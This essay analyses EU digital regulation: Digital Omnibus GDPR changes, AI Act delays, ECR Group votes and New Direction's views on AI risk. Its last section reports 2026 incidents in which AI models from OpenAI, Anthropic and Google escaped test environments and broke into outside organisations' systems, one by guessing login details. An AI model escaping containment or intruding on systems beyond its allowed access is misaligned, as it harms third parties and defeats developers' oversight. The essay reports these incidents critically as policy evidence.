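Business groups fear that the reform will achieve too little. BusinessEurope's *Ensuring effective burden reduction in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) warned in March about the direction of the Council's discussions. Associations of technology and medical device companies later published a *Joint Industry Statement* that cites Draghi on complexity and fragmentation and argues that overlapping and often contradictory rules create needless costs. This is a strong argument for merging laws and reporting duties, but it does not by itself justify narrowing the definition of personal data.

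In *Why GDPR reform isn't enough*, the Brussels think tank ECIPE raises a different objection, that the planned changes tinker at the edges and miss the larger causes of Europe's weakness. Marcelin, citing Bradford, also doubts that simplification will be enough to raise innovation, and Draghi's own diagnosis supports that doubt.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council dropped the most disputed proposal, a change to the GDPR's definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the governments want to keep the present definition and add standards for replacing names with codes. They also want to make AI training easier and change the rules on cookies. The Irish minister Helen McEntee, quoted in The Brussels Times' *New EU data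 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), promised high standards of privacy. But Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), published by the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, argues that the Council's plan makes data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection.

As of early December 2026, these changes remain proposals because the Council still has to agree a final text with the Parliament. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part, according to the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The DSA and the DMA are outside both main proposals and come under the Digital Fitness Check, a wider Commission review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The review changes no law, so the Commission would need to make a new proposal to amend the DSA or the DMA.

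### The AI Omnibus and its new deadlines

The AI Omnibus moved much faster because the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 and the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records the final adoption on 29 June. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

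The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI used as a safety component in products covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

Besides the delay, the law lets makers of machinery follow only the safety law for their sector, which must ensure an equivalent level of protection, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Some relief for small firms now extends to slightly larger ones, and the Commission's AI Office takes over more of the enforcement for certain general-purpose systems. The law also bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies had to comply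 with the ban by 2 December 2026.

The machinery change is simplification if the sector's rules give equal protection. The postponement is harder to classify. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and the duties might have protected few people. But applicants for jobs or loans must now wait 16 months longer for safeguards that legislators had promised them. If the standards arrive and the new dates hold, the delay will have been mainly practical, but another postponement would look much more like deregulation.

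### How the ECR Group voted

The ECR Group first supported the AI Omnibus and then mostly abstained. According to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*, two parliamentary committees approved Parliament's version on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP who handled the file for the group, called the vote a partial step forward. He wanted the EU to remove obligations that companies cannot carry out, set realistic timelines and leave more room for research and business use.

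The full Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators*, an undated statement probably about that vote, the ECR Group says it supported the compromise "with clear reservations". It accuses the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal group Renew Europe of talking about competitiveness while voting against measures to reduce the burden on business.

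The final vote on 16 June was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that 62 ECR Group members abstained, 13 voted in favour and none voted against. The day before, Müller had said the law did not go far enough in simplifying the rules or supporting AI, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Parliament did not vote on the group's amendments because a majority backed the compromise. Renew Europe also thought the changes fell short, yet 57 of its 68 voting members supported the law. The Greens and The Left saw no need to reopen the AI Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", though they welcomed the new ban.

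By abstaining, the ECR Group protested without endangering the postponement it wanted. The group sought fewer rules, but in March it had also proposed that the Commission keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. The committees rejected that amendment. The proposal fits the distrust of large technology companies expressed at New Direction's conference. Assita Kanko, another ECR MEP, said that protecting fundamental rights and enabling innovation "must go hand in hand".

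The ECR Group was already cautious about regulation before the AI Act. Its undated statement *We are at pivotal point*, which predates the law, presented a parliamentary report by its British member Ashley Fox that warned against over-hasty regulation but also called for a code of ethics and accountable algorithms. New Direction shares several leading politicians with the group, so their similar views are unsurprising, but the overlap is not evidence that the foundation influenced the AI Omnibus or the group's votes on it.

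## How the risks of AI appear in the argument

Authors and speakers at New Direction mean different things by the dangers of AI. Some mean harm to individuals' rights, such as a biased loan decision. Others worry about government surveillance and AI in war, or about Europe depending on Chinese technology. They say least about people losing control of a very capable system or using one to cause a catastrophe. A remedy for one danger may not work against another. Lighter rules, for example, might help Europe compete with China but would not help a developer keep control of its own model.

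### Rights, surveillance and China in the 2021 magazine

Zīle describes the EU's stance on AI as "caution, if not outright fear", citing a special committee of the European Parliament where most of the nearly 1,400 amendments to a draft report on AI dealt with risks and few with ways to promote the technology. Zīle does not say which of those risks were imaginary. Kehris dismisses most of the risks, calling them "limited and mostly unfounded", and expects companies to resolve them over time. Kehris sees a bigger risk in the EU having too little AI and being shaped by applications from elsewhere.

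Kehris offers no evidence for this confidence in companies. They have good reason to fix faults that their customers notice, but less reason to fix those that harm other people, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system. Thomas Bolander, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, takes such harm more seriously in the same magazine. Bolander sees threats to fairness, transparency and trust, and predicts that whoever develops "good AI" will win the race in the long run because it will become the global norm. Bolander mainly wants better algorithms, since more data and computing power would not be enough to make AI trustworthy.

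Elisabeth Braw calls AI "potentially highly dangerous" and comes closer than anyone else in the magazine to discussing the risk of losing control of it. Braw cites a warning by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, that machines will tyrannise people unless humanity acts together to stop them. But most of Braw's article is about China, where facial-recognition cameras keep people under constant watch. European cities also use Chinese-made cameras, and Braw asks whether democracies should buy from manufacturers whose products help to monitor the Uyghurs.

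Braw proposes both regulation and investment. If other governments do not agree on technical and ethical standards, China's will probably become the default. The EU could therefore draft rules and invite other countries to sign them, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could perhaps police them. Braw expects China to resist at first but thinks it might later join for fear of losing business. Europe also needs its own research and companies, because hoping that the United States will keep up with China is "hardly a strategy". Zīle and Braw both fear dependence on foreign technology, but Zīle thinks EU regulation makes the problem worse, while Braw sees the EU's power to regulate as one of its few advantages.

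Francisco Rivera-Batiz of Columbia University is more concerned with what governments could do with AI. Software that manages traffic can also track people without their knowledge, and governments can use AI to suppress opposition. Rivera-Batiz considers military AI perhaps the most dangerous use. Autonomous weapons depend on reliable data and secure software, which terrorists or rogue states might steal, and competition between the great powers could start an arms race like the nuclear one. He calls for new treaties on military AI, UN monitoring of human rights violations, and independent bodies with the power to control unethical uses.

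The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so making it stricter or looser would not address the danger that most troubles Rivera-Batiz. The magazine's case for more international governance is therefore compatible with its case against EU regulation. A conservative could, for example, support a treaty on autonomous weapons and still want fewer rules for hiring software.

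### What Cleppe means by the real risks

Pieter Cleppe, editor in chief of the website Brussels Report, makes the magazine's most direct attempt to connect regulation with danger. He predicts in his article's title that the AI Act will "fail to prevent the real risks", but he never lists them. He spends the opening pages on geopolitics, citing Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will dominate the world, Elon Musk's fear that competition over AI could cause a third world war, and the nearly 350 contracts for AI-related equipment that China's army and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020.

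The risk that Cleppe explains in most detail comes from foundation models, also called general-purpose models. Cleppe's main source is Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology. Brown saw a loophole in the draft law, which regulated particular uses of AI but not the models behind them. A model without a declared purpose might escape the law. If it had an anti-Muslim bias, that bias could spread to news articles, teaching materials and chatbots. The regulatory burden would fall on small European firms that build applications rather than on the large American and Chinese companies that own the models.

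Sébastien Krier of Stanford University added that when many products rely on one model, an attacker who corrupts its training data can affect all of them. Cleppe's "real risks" are thus mainly biased or vulnerable foundation models, along with the military consequences of falling behind. Cleppe leaves out loss of control over AI and mentions artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to learn any intellectual task a human can, only as the "most futuristic prospect" in the field.

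Cleppe proposes a large programme to identify the regulatory hurdles for digital businesses in the EU and "scrap them one by one", preferably by having member states recognise each other's rules instead of adopting common ones. This remedy does not follow from the criticism. Brown wanted the EU to regulate the general qualities of an AI system, including bias and the ability to show users how certain an answer is. Under mutual recognition, a developer could choose the member state with the mildest rules and sell a flawed model throughout the EU.

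The proposal makes more sense as a way to help European developers grow, so that Europe relies less on a few foreign models. More competition would reduce the damage from a fault in any one model, though it would not make the models safer. Cleppe also admits that it would be premature to judge the AI Act while the technology is so uncertain, which is a more cautious position than the title suggests. Legislators later added rules for the models Brown was worried about.

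### The 2025 panel on AI and human beings

New Direction returned to the subject at its 2025 conference, in the session on AI and human beings. The programme description begins with the fear that the West will lose ground to authoritarian regimes that use AI without regard for human rights. It then turns to the question of what remains of "human agency, responsibility, and identity in a world driven by algorithms". According to the description, conservatives should defend the primacy of the human person and make innovation serve free nations.

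This is a much more serious view of risk than Kehris's. But the panel description leaves open whether Europe can protect its values while remaining competitive. These goals can conflict because a race against authoritarian states rewards speed, and ethical limits can slow developers down. Europe would have to persuade its rivals to accept similar limits, find limits that do little harm to its competitiveness, or accept some disadvantage. Braw's plan for global standards is an attempt at persuasion. The description proposes no law, treaty or other means of enforcing ethical limits.

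The speakers came from organisations with different priorities. Max Rangeley represented the Cobden Centre, a British think tank named after the nineteenth-century free trader Richard Cobden, and Gavin Haynes represented the conservative Danube Institute in Budapest. Andrzej Zybertowicz, listed as representing the Polish foundation Polska Wielki Projekt, is a sociologist and former security adviser to President Andrzej Duda who has warned about AI for years. In an interview with Bobołowicz (2023), he urged more caution about a technology that he said people would soon be unable to escape.

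Zybertowicz's own writing is bleaker. *Czym jest i będzie XXI wiek w dziedzinie nowych technologii* argues that information technology has already damaged public knowledge so badly that civilisation can no longer properly recognise and solve its own problems, and that AI, which people expected to solve humanity's hardest problems, may instead become the greatest multiplier of other threats. At a debate in Skierniewice, Zybertowicz warned that algorithms were stealing childhood, distorting identity and threatening Polish culture, according to the Polish local news site eglos.pl. The site's report ends with the hope that AI could still emancipate people, provided they first regain power over the algorithms.

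Zīle would probably call this fear. Yet it comes from a guest New Direction invited, and it is hard to see how people could regain power over algorithms without imposing some duties on the companies that run them. Zybertowicz's concern for childhood and national culture also shows that conservative worries about AI can differ from the worries about discrimination common in Brussels. However, inviting a speaker does not mean endorsing his views, and the programme does not record what the speakers said.

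### Duties for models with systemic risk

The 2021 proposal discussed in the magazine did not include the duties for models with systemic risk, the part of the AI Act that most closely addresses the danger of losing control of AI. The final law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it, the kind of threshold that Draghi later criticised. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it fail. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

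In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission counts loss of control among these risks. The Commission also says that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice that sets out how companies can comply. It commits them to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties. It can ask a company to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

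New Direction is not known to have published anything about these duties, although it held its 2025 conference less than three months before they began to apply. Zīle's and Cleppe's objections therefore apply to a draft that regulated uses of AI, and neither has shown in the magazine that duties for a small number of very powerful models would stifle European innovation. Kehris's view that companies will deal with the risks themselves does cover these models, and events in 2026 tested it.

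### The AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. It found information online and guessed login details, treating the systems as part of the test.

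The Commission began by writing to more than 30 AI companies in late August with questions about safety and security, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

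The European Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies and could start that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

The incidents can support the AI Act. Companies that had strong reasons to contain their models failed to do so, and outsiders suffered the consequences. The companies also volunteered less information than the AI Office wanted. Soares writes that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a legally required report on another incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. These facts are strong evidence against Kehris's expectation that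 the industry will resolve the risks by itself. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Reuters that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems because they cover a model's whole life.

Lawyers are less sure that the rules cover these cases. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act product legislation, centred on when a company places something on the market. There is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In 2021 Cleppe mentioned, without objecting, the Council presidency's plan to exempt systems developed solely for scientific research.

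Enforcement is weak in other ways too. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its powers, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing a restriction on one model can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. Pandit would prefer regulators to specify safeguards in advance, possibly including a ban on internet access until a developer has solved the safety problem.

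Both Zīle and Cleppe quote criticism of the GDPR from Axel Voss, a German MEP from the European People's Party. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, Voss said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the EU had neglected liability for AI, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A politician can think that data protection law obstructs useful products and still want stricter control of the most powerful models.

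Half of Cleppe's prediction looks stronger than it did in 2021, since the AI Act may miss an important danger. But the suspected gap is an exemption, and scrapping rules would widen it. Liability might appeal more to free-market conservatives, because it makes companies pay for the damage they cause without prescribing how they must work. However, Gori points out that under EU product liability law a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against its will. Liability is also a poor deterrent to a catastrophe so costly that no company could pay for it.

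A critic of the AI Act could still object that Europe is regulating technology it does not make. Virkkunen concedes that the most capable models come from the United States and China, and withdrawing one from the EU market would hurt European firms that depend on it. But access to the European market may be the EU's strongest means of pressure. Winning the race against authoritarian states, the main concern of New Direction's panel description, would not have prevented these incidents either. American companies developed the models, which broke into other organisations' systems during the companies' own tests.
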